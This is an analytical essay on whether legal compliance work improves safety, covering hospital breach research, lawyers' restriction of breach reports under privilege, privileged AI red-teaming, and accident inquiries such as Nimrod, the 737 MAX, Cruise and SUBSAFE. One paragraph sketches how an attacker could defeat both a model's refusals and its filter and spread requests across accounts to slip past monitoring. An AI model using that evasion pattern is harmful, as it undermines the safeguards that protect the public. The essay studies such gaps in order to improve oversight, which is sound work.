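The figure for hospitals run for profit, many of which belong to chains, may have the same problem. Its margin of error runs from about 6 to more than 1,000 times the odds. The two research teams also disagree about teaching hospitals. Angst and colleagues placed them mostly in the safer group, but Kwon and Johnson found in 2014 that academic institutions had more than twice the failure rate of others, even after allowing for size.

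Outside healthcare, *Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 US-listed companies over eight years, found that spending on security measures alone may not prevent breaches, and that companies also need to be more aware of threats and how to counter them. An AI developer's list of safeguards is probably also a poor guide to how well they work.

### Breaches that nobody reports

All these studies count only the breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. Even when a hospital discovers an incident, its lawyers may decide that it falls outside the duty to disclose.

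Better security can make a hospital's record look worse. In the 2012 analysis of the survey of 250 organisations, those with strong auditing had 93% lower odds of a clean record. Kwon and Johnson attribute this to audits helping organisations find and report breaches rather than prevent them. The same could be true of the security tools that were associated with more breaches in Angst and colleagues' study, since intrusion detection was one of them. Angst and colleagues suggest instead that hospitals with impressive security may attract hackers who want to boast. They also considered whether breaches had led hospitals to buy more tools, but the results hardly changed when they compared tools in one year with breaches in another.

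This research probably understates the benefits of compliance, because a hospital that starts obeying the law will usually look harder for breaches and so find more of them. The finding that compliance reduces breaches at weak hospitals is fairly safe from this objection, since better detection would have hidden the improvement. A more serious doubt is that managers who overrate their compliance may also overlook their breaches. Detection is a bigger problem for the finding that legal pressure makes voluntary investment less effective. If a law makes hospitals look harder for breaches or disclose more of them, their investments will seem to achieve less even when they prevent just as many. The finding may also reflect diminishing returns, so it is weak evidence of displacement.

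A later study, Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), has a stronger design and concerns a duty much more like those in frontier AI law. The federal government encouraged healthcare providers to adopt electronic records and asked them to attest that they met certain standards. The version for individual clinicians, given in SOAPware's *13. Protect Electronic Health Information*, requires them to confirm that they have analysed their security risks and corrected the deficiencies they found. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of these standards with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how their breaches changed.

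Hospitals that attested to meeting the standards had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but didn't improve further the following year. A duty to assess risks and vouch for the result can therefore be associated with a real improvement, though it may happen only once. Matching doesn't rule out that the attesting hospitals were already improving, and the standards covered electronic records as well as security.

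Accidental breaches by hospital staff rose at first and later fell, while malicious breaches by staff showed no connection with attestation. The initial rise may have occurred because employees made mistakes while getting used to new systems, or because the risk analysis uncovered mistakes that had gone unnoticed. A regulator who looked only at the first year would have concluded that attestation made staff more careless.

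## Interviews on lawyers' control of safety and security information

Interviews suggest that lawyers often restrict information that engineers need to prevent another breach, mainly because of the rules on what a company must hand over when somebody sues it. Unlike breach statistics, interviews can show what investigators wrote down after a breach and what lawyers told them to leave out.

### Why companies hire investigators through a lawyer

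In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Customers suing over stolen data can demand the company's emails about the theft and any report on how it happened. Legal privilege limits these demands. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with outside experts whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

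Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an AI developer's filter stopped working, an engineer can't make that fact privileged by emailing it to a lawyer, though a request for legal advice about the failure may be privileged.

A company that hires a security firm itself will therefore probably have to give the firm's report to the people suing it, but it may not have to if its lawyer hires the firm to help with legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what lawyers do to make such reports more likely to be protected from disclosure, and the drawbacks of doing so.

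Their main example is the American bank Capital One, where a 2019 breach exposed the personal data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired a law firm, and together they hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report explained which defences had failed and what the bank should change. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. The court noted that dozens of technical employees had received the report and that Mandiant had already had a contract with the bank before the breach.

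Engineers find a report more useful when it includes recommendations, circulates to the people who run the systems, and comes from an investigator who already knows the network. In court, these features often count against protecting the report from disclosure, so a lawyer who wants to protect the next one has reason to make it less useful to engineers.

### What lawyers tell investigators to leave out

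Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. The table lists the main practices they found.

| What lawyers often do | How it may help in court | How it can weaken security |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for no final report | There is no report to hand over | Staff can't look up what went wrong |
| Keep recommendations out of writing | Plaintiffs can't point to advice the company ignored | Staff misremember complex advice and can't cite it when asking for money |
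| Limit who sees the findings | The work looks like legal advice | People who run the systems don't learn how they failed |
| Join or relay discussions between investigators and staff | The lawyer appears to direct the work | The investigation slows down and evidence may disappear |
| Hire a new security firm | The investigation looks separate from ordinary business | Investigators have to learn the network in the middle of a crisis |

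All 23 breach lawyers whose answers the researchers analysed said they did not always encourage a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about three quarters of his cases had produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and a quarter or fewer afterwards. An investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

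Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented, even though the company could have learned the most from them.

When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it closely. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Some of this editing is harmless, such as removing adjectives, but the repair team needs to know that the server was vulnerable.

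Lawyers worried most about written recommendations. If a report listed nine improvements, the company made three, and an attacker later exploited one of the other six, the report would be evidence that the company had ignored a warning. Lawyers therefore preferred to pass on recommendations orally, but this doesn't work for every kind of advice. One investigator pointed out that he couldn't read a client 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that the person listening might leave the company before finishing the work.

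Many lawyers limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision makers. Employees who knew the systems best might join a call to answer a question and then have to leave. An investigator complained that short-lived evidence could disappear while he waited for a lawyer to pass on a request.

Investigators also had commercial reasons not to object. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined the lists of approved firms that 24 cyber insurers gave their customers and found that one law firm had a relationship with 80% of the insurers. An investigator who depends on such a firm for the next job may hesitate to suggest tests that its lawyers didn't request. At one investigation company, new case managers learned to pay more attention to the lawyer's wishes than to the attacked company's.

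*Lessons Lost* draws on the same 69 interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings, but it adds detail about what insurers learn. An insurer could compare thousands of breaches to find out which defences work, but one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Insurers mostly relied on lawyers' oral summaries, which several insurers found vague or inaccurate.

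Law firms still recommend part of this approach. Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response*, published in June 2026, advises companies to consider hiring investigators through a lawyer, under a three-party agreement, to help preserve privilege.

The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but weaker evidence of how much damage they do. Most investigators thought unwritten findings harmed security in the long run. Most lawyers thought companies were just as likely to act on oral advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed. Both groups had a financial interest in their answers, because investigators can use written recommendations to sell further services, and lawyers earn fees by running the response. Nobody measured whether companies without written reports had more breaches later. A good start would be to measure how legal strategies affect the time it takes to contain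 an attack, as Woods and colleagues suggest.

Lawyers can also improve an investigation. They know whom the company must notify, and many are competent project managers. Their caution about early guesses is sometimes justified. In one case, the chief executive learned that attackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps later showed that the breach had begun before that computer was compromised.

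### Tests before anything goes wrong

Most safety work at an AI developer happens before any harm, so the interviewees' comments on security tests done before a breach may be more relevant than their comments on breach investigations. American courts rarely protect such tests from discovery, because nobody can reasonably expect a lawsuit over a breach that hasn't happened and because testing is usually part of running the business. After the health insurer Premera suffered a breach in 2015, a court refused to treat the company's 2013 and 2014 technology audits as privileged, even though lawyers had supervised them.

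Most interviewees thought that legal discovery was only a theoretical deterrent to companies testing their own security, because the benefits of finding a weakness early far outweighed the risk that the report would end up in court. Lawyers mostly softened the language of the reports, for example by removing bright red warnings or unrealistic deadlines. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that concerns about confidentiality have little effect on this early testing.

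There were some worrying exceptions. One lawyer told testers to leave an alarming report in draft, and another said that particularly negative assessments never reached the client. If a lawyer doesn't pass on a report, the client's managers can't fix the weaknesses it describes.

The reassuring general finding may not apply to frontier AI. A company with poor network security has a selfish reason to look for problems, because it is likely to be a victim itself and an attack can shut down its business. But if an AI model helps somebody build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. The developer still has reasons to test, including its reputation and its employees' consciences, but a lawyer who sees test results mainly as evidence for a future plaintiff may meet less resistance.

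### The case for privilege

The main argument for privilege is that people speak more frankly when nobody can use their words against them. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies need frank assessments to improve their security, but that plaintiffs can use them as a roadmap. Without any privilege, an engineer might hesitate to ask a lawyer whether the company must report a weakness, and the company might then fail to meet a legal duty.

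Lawyers commissioned fewer written reports after the Capital One decision weakened their confidence in privilege, which supports this argument. Clearer and stronger protection might therefore lead investigators to write more. The problem seems to be partly that the protection is uncertain and partly that a company can get it only by putting a lawyer in charge of technical work.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would address both difficulties. It would protect investigators' reports and messages between the company's technical staff about the response to a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share this material with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing protection. They also suggest a rule to stop plaintiffs from using a company's response to a breach as evidence that its earlier security was inadequate. American courts already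 have a similar rule for measures such as repairs and new safety devices.

The new privilege would not cover tests done before a breach. The interviews gave little reason to think that companies need protection for these tests, and plaintiffs and regulators need them to find out whether a company was careless.

On its own, the proposal would make it harder to hold a careless company responsible, so Schwarcz and colleagues would combine it with compulsory disclosure. Companies might have to report more breaches to the government, or use automatic tools to preserve system logs and disk copies for a future lawsuit. Plaintiffs would get the evidence but not the engineers' discussion of it. The payment card industry already partly separates evidence from discussion, because its rules require a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results with an industry council.

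An AI version could protect engineers' discussion of an incident but require the developer to preserve the model, its filters and the relevant conversations. This would be harder to do well than for an ordinary break-in, because a log may show which password an attacker used, while a conversation with a model doesn't show why training didn't prevent the model from helping. Outsiders would probably still need some of the engineers' analysis, and mandatory incident reports that include a root cause analysis could supply it.

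### Privacy officers who changed practice

Other interviews support a more favourable view of compliance staff. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. The interviews suggested that the focus of privacy work was moving beyond notices and consent forms towards preventing uses of data that would violate consumers' expectations, even though critics called American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. Bamberger and Mulligan partly credited the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, along with privacy advocates, pressure from markets and the media, and the growing privacy profession.

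They later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, conducting more than 100 interviews in all, including some with engineers and regulators. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that the best companies each had a senior privacy officer who had access to the board and regularly dealt with regulators and advocates outside the company. These companies also placed privacy specialists inside their business units, where they could raise a problem while engineers were still designing the product.

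Leading companies in the United States and Germany were the most likely to work this way. Privacy officers in France had less seniority, those in Spain concentrated on compliance and government relations, and companies in both countries described more box-ticking. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground*, associate this pattern with more rule-bound national systems. The pattern fits poorly with Edelman's theory, in which vague laws give companies room for symbolic compliance. But the four European countries shared a legal framework, so the text of the law can't fully explain the differences between them, and the privacy officer's status may matter as much.

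Bamberger and Mulligan also cite Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information identifying a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later, Yahoo went to a secret court to fight the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data. They say the law hadn't changed in the meantime, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources. Yahoo had also faced lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing, so the stronger privacy staff may not fully explain the change.

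The legal scholar Ari Waldman's own interviews led him to the gloomier conclusion that companies often reduced privacy law to paperwork. Waldman (2018) argues that the engineers who design products have to make privacy a priority.

The disagreement may result largely from whom the researchers interviewed. Well-regarded privacy officers probably run better programmes than most, and may sincerely overestimate how much influence their ideas have. An engineer is more likely to know whether anybody changed the design. Both accounts could be true of the same company if it had a thoughtful privacy policy and a product team that rarely used it. A researcher who interviewed only the head of compliance at an AI developer could likewise overestimate how much compliance affects engineering.

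The contrast with breach lawyers seems to have more to do with timing. A privacy officer can advise engineers before a product is finished, and unclear law gives the engineers a reason to ask for that advice. Breach lawyers are brought in after a breach, when unclear rules on privilege give them a reason to discourage people from writing things down. A frontier developer's legal team may have to do both jobs. It would probably help if one lawyer worked with the safety engineers from the beginning and another prepared for lawsuits, so that engineers knew which job their adviser was doing.

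### Privileged red-teaming

Law firms now offer to help test AI systems. Luminos.Law, a firm of lawyers and data scientists that ZwillGen later acquired, advertised that it could test generative AI "under legal privilege" (ZwillGen, 2024). Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke report in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that lawyers increasingly do red-teaming themselves. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes red-teaming for legal and compliance risks as a complement to technical testing.

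This could improve safety if it leads a nervous company to run tests it would otherwise avoid. But the protection may be weaker than clients hope, because a court following the reasoning in the Premera case could treat routine pre-release testing as ordinary business even if a lawyer supervised it. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work doesn't become privileged just because a law requires it, though they acknowledge that other experts are less sure.

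A test has a better chance of being protected if it is done solely to help a lawyer give legal advice. In a case involving the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected a consultant's communications because the lawyer had hired the consultant only to help analyse whether the company met a payment card security standard. By analogy, a test of whether a chatbot's answers break consumer law may be easier to protect than a general test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, even though the general test is much more important for preventing a catastrophe.

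If privilege did hold, it could lead to the same restrictions that breach lawyers impose. An engineer repairing a filter needs the exact requests that got past it, so a lawyer's summary that testers found "some weaknesses" would be nearly useless. Outside red-teamers who depended on a law firm for work might also be reluctant to go beyond its instructions.

A developer could avoid this by having its engineers test the model and circulate the results normally, while its lawyers prepare a separate legal opinion. Breach lawyers mostly rejected parallel investigations as unnecessary and too expensive. The extra cost should be smaller for a developer that follows the EU Code, because it already has to run evaluations and give the relevant results to the AI Office.

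American courts disagree about whether a company that gives privileged material to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. A cautious lawyer may therefore want a report to a regulator to contain as little as the rules allow. Under an American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, submitting a required report doesn't waive privilege. A similar provision in AI laws would remove one reason to leave information out of reports.

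A regulator's power also affects how much information it gets. One breach lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, because his clients needed a good relationship with it. Many lawyers thought requests from the Federal Trade Commission weren't worth answering. A state insurance regulator that could revoke a company's licence usually got the information it wanted. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, so it should get information more easily than a regulator that can't compel an answer. Even so, a regulator has to judge whether the answers are complete, as in the dispute over what the driverless car company Cruise told officials after a 2023 crash.

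### Child-safety research at Meta

Lawyers may also influence what a company studies. On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified about the company's virtual reality products at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) hearing. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), six current and former employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021. They said the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users.

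A letter to Meta published by Senator Blackburn's office describes allegations that the company used attorney-client privilege to conceal research and required data to be destroyed. According to one whistleblower, Meta did not study harms such as bullying and grooming in virtual reality. Researchers allegedly couldn't ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. In the breach interviews, lawyers mostly affected how investigators recorded and shared their findings, whereas in this case the company might never have learned about the harm.

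In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) said that four years at Meta, where she led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, had convinced her that the company had no interest in prioritizing users' safety. Meta spokesperson Dani Lever rejected the allegations, saying the disclosure had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". In written answers after the hearing, Sattizahn (2025) called Lever's claim baseless and cited six sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

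These accounts deserve serious weight because they are first-hand, sworn and backed by documents. But they come from one side of a dispute, and a congressional hearing doesn't test evidence as thoroughly as a trial. They also concern virtual reality research, not the teams that test Meta's AI models.

If the allegations are true, they support the worry that companies have less reason to investigate harms that fall mainly on other people. AI safety laws partly counter this by requiring developers to assess certain severe risks. A lawyer can't safely tell a team that follows the EU Code to stop testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but could much more easily discourage a study of a harm the laws don't mention.

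## Accident investigations in defence, aviation and driverless cars

Interviews record what people are willing to say about their work, but after a serious accident, investigators can often also read the emails, drafts and sign-off sheets and compare them with what the machine did. They can trace how an organisation met its safety duties on paper while a danger remained. They can't measure how often this happens, because people rarely investigate aircraft that land safely. If 100 aircraft have equally careless safety documents and one catches fire, investigators will read that aircraft's documents and may blame the fire on faults that the other 99 share.

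### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define "safety work" as any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as filling in a risk assessment for a scaffold. They distinguish it from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury, which depends on whether the scaffold holds. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. A firm may also do it to reassure a client or satisfy a regulator.

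The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* criticises a scheme that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders, administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. At an AI developer, a Model Report is mostly demonstrated safety work, and a better filter is the nearest thing to physical safety work. The blogger objects that the scheme leaves out the real purpose of safety, which is helping people tackle risk. The objection has some force for AI, because red-teaming mainly produces knowledge of a weakness, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds.

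*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that their organisations made it hard for them to do physical safety work. Many couldn't say what a given task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives came first. An ethnography can't show whether more workers got hurt as a result. The paperwork also may not have taken any engineers' time, since these were specialist safety staff.

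Rae, Provan and their colleagues call procedures, documents and roles "safety clutter" when they exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter can come from duplication, from applying a rule where the hazard it addresses doesn't exist, or from describing a task in more detail than anyone needs. An AI developer that writes up one incident in three formats for three governments is producing duplicate work, which is clutter at least from the engineers' point of view.

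Clutter is easier to define than to identify. For example, a record of who last changed a filter looks useless until the filter fails. Critics of this school of safety research also complain that its supporters have published no good evidence that their ideas reduce accidents. Still, the distinction raises an awkward question for regulators. In its session *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, the Australian workplace safety agency Comcare asked what evidence regulators have when they try to influence frontline work indirectly, by regulating management systems. Management-based AI laws rely on the same indirect influence.

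### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, later investigated why nobody had dealt with the danger, and the government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

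Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Preparing this one required identifying, assessing and reducing any hazard that could cause a catastrophe. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

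BAE had listed the hazard that led to the fatal loss of Nimrod XV230 as H73. According to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, when BAE handed over its work in 2004 it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning.

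A careful reader of the reports could have seen that the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. He was sure that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. His claim is more convincing than most strong claims made in hindsight, when everyone knows which hazard mattered, because BAE had already written the hazard down.

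The compliance work hid the danger, because everyone who hadn't read the safety case assumed from its signature that somebody had checked. It did not cause the fire, since the design flaws dated from about 1969 to 1989.

It is less clear that the paperwork displaced anything. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The Nimrod case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, which the ministry could have spent on the aircraft. But it took almost none of the time of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods, who had no part in writing it and few of whom knew it existed. The Nimrod safety case failed partly because it used too little of engineers' time, whereas the required work in the invented example of the safety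 team with 100 hours used that time up.

Pressure inside the ministry could also explain the inattention. *The Nimrod Review* concludes that years of budget cuts and reorganisation, including a target to cut the output costs of the ministry's logistics organisation by 20% in five years, distracted people from airworthiness. A team under that pressure might have neglected H73 even if no law had required a safety case.

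Haddon-Cave's inquiry had no statutory powers, worked on the ministry's premises and borrowed some of its staff. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington nevertheless thought the inquiry's independence was beyond doubt, because it named the people it considered incompetent.

Haddon-Cave looked beyond the Nimrod and listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general, which partly answers the worry that investigators see only failures. Many safety cases were far too long, sometimes to justify the consultant's fee. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the argument. Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same about railways. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. These accounts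 make it unlikely that the Nimrod was an exception, though nobody counted how many safety cases were bad.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable. He recommended that the ministry write them in-house, make them much shorter, give operators and maintainers a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also warned about goal-structured notation, which draws a safety argument as a tree of claims and evidence. He had seen diagrams that were yards long, and thought such complexity gave people false comfort.

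His advice applies fairly directly to the safety reports that frontier developers now write. Tests of such a report would include whether the engineers who run the safeguards helped write it and still use it, and whether it states plainly which risks the company hasn't finished assessing.

### Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod's paperwork was visibly incomplete, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a design can pass each required step and still contain a fatal flaw. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high.

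An American aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets safety regulations. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. Reuters reported that the panel found the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and nobody had made a single, top-down assessment of the system.

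Suppose, as a simplified example not taken from the certification files, that one document establishes that a sensor rarely fails, a second that a pilot can easily correct one unwanted push of the nose, and a third that a crew will recognise the problem within seconds. Each finding may be reasonable, but none describes the crew's situation if a broken sensor makes the software push the nose down repeatedly while other alarms are sounding. The first two safety issues in the FAA (2021) review of the aircraft were that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could repeat its commands after resetting.

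A review panel found that the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS prevented it from properly assessing what Boeing proposed for the 737 Max (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that too few FAA specialists worked on the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* said Boeing was in effect auditing its own design.

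The findings point to a shortage of skilled people with the time and independence to read the documents together, so it would be hard to describe this as a case of too much compliance work. A reviewer paid by the company may still do the job well, and will usually understand the design better than a government inspector, but needs protection from the managers whose schedule is at stake.

AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of assessing a system in pieces. One team tests how often a model refuses dangerous requests, another measures how many the filter catches, and a third estimates how quickly monitoring staff block an abusive account. If all three report good results, a lawyer can combine them into a respectable document. But an attacker who finds phrasing that defeats both the model and the filter, and spreads the requests over many accounts, faces much weaker defences than the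 document implies. The company would only find this out by attacking the whole system at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board drew a similar lesson from the crashes when, as Insurance Journal reported, it called for better flight testing of such systems.

### Cruise and the missing sentence

Engineers at Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, found the crucial fact within hours of an accident and told their colleagues. The company then left it out of two reports to its federal regulator.

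On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Cruise later explained that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi therefore tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The best account of what followed is a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for its clients, Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) published it, although every page carried a claim of attorney-client privilege. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any regulators.

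The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires driverless car companies to report crashes like this one within a day and to send updates after 10 and 30 days. Each report must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also regulated Cruise through permits. The timeline shows how the most important fact got lost on 3 October.

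| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, posts in a channel with 77 members that the taxi moved after the impact, with the pedestrian apparently underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare to meet NHTSA, and a deputy general counsel calls the taxi's movement the "biggest issue" |
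| 10:30 a.m. | The engineer tries to play a video of the crash for NHTSA over a poor home internet connection, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | The DMV gets a similar briefing, while a paralegal who doesn't know about the dragging circulates a draft of the written report |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers explain the dragging to senior leaders and ask whether to ground the fleet until they can fix the software |
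| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files the written report, which doesn't mention the dragging |

Cruise planned to play the video without explaining it and wait for questions. NHTSA's officials couldn't see it properly, so they didn't ask. Afterwards one of Cruise's lawyers wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the taxi started moving again, and that he expected questions once the agency had the full version. Within hours the same lawyer was helping revise the written report. The revisions changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but no one discussed adding that the taxi had dragged her.

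For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. Someone replied that there wasn't, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported no updates. No lawyer appears to have reviewed the filing. The employee who had set up the reporting system, and who later said that the report should have included the full details, was on holiday when the crash happened. Cruise finally included the dragging in its 30-day report after General Motors pressed for it, although one of its lawyers argued that it could wait for a separate recall notice.

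Compliance work at Cruise didn't take time from the engineers who analysed the crash. The press was a bigger distraction. Early news stories wrongly blamed the taxi for the original collision, and Quinn Emanuel found that senior leaders became fixated on correcting them. Staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after many of their colleagues learned that it had moved again.

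The omission mattered for safety because it delayed the regulators, who could overrule the company. At the 12:40 meeting the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". They pointed to the cars' overall driving record, which may have been a respectable reason. But NHTSA and the DMV could have formed their own view that day if Cruise had told them plainly about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, three weeks after the engineers had raised the question.

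Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm had some contrary evidence, including secondhand accounts that an employee who attended the DMV meeting had been relieved that the officials didn't notice the dragging. But Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which makes an intention to hide the dragging less likely. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent therefore looks too generous, at least for the company's written report.

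Quinn Emanuel recommended that senior lawyers and government-affairs staff lead disclosure, because they are trained for it, with engineers supplying technical explanations. This is only partly persuasive. The engineer did fail to mention the dragging in the meetings, but he had told his colleagues about it in the middle of the night, whereas the recipients of the paralegal's draft included two lawyers who knew about it. The firm's other suggestion seems better. A small permanent team, including lawyers, engineers and safety staff, would be responsible for the accuracy of every report and answer to the chief executive. The team would need someone with enough authority to insist that reports include embarrassing facts.

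### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has strict rules and requires a lot of paperwork, and it seems to work. The Navy created it two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a sea trial on 10 April 1963 with 129 men on board, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships.

Before the trial, a shipyard had used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand sea pressure. It found that 14% were substandard, which suggested that more than 400 bad joints might remain. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the yard had tested joints only where doing so wouldn't delay the ship. The engineers had a clear warning, but no rule required anyone to act on it before the submarine dived.

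SUBSAFE covers only the systems that keep water out of a submarine and allow it to surface if water gets in. A repair to these systems doesn't count as finished until there is "objective quality evidence" for it, such as a measurement or test result that somebody else can verify. When workers open up a certified system, a procedure called re-entry control records who authorised the job, what they changed and which tests they must repeat. Auditors check each submarine and, separately, the organisations that do the work. The engineers who set the technical requirements are independent of the manager who has to deliver the submarine on time, so that manager can't waive a requirement to meet the deadline.

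According to Sullivan's figures, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the following 40 years. It lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, and that submarine did not have SUBSAFE certification.

Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 13 to one, but SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit. Over the same period, the Navy also replaced its older boats with better designs and probably trained its crews better. No comparable fleet went without the programme. In an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, volunteer researchers who studied thousands of pages of newly released documents say SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss of the *Thresher*. That is plausible but not very surprising, because the Navy designed the programme in response to that accident.

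Both SUBSAFE and the Nimrod safety case relied on documents, but the amount of documentation matters less than whether a missing record can stop a launch. A SUBSAFE record describes a particular joint, and the people who worked on that joint help produce it. If the test result is missing, the submarine isn't certified. The Nimrod's safety case was a general argument by people who had little to do with running the aircraft, and it was signed off with 40% of the hazards still open.

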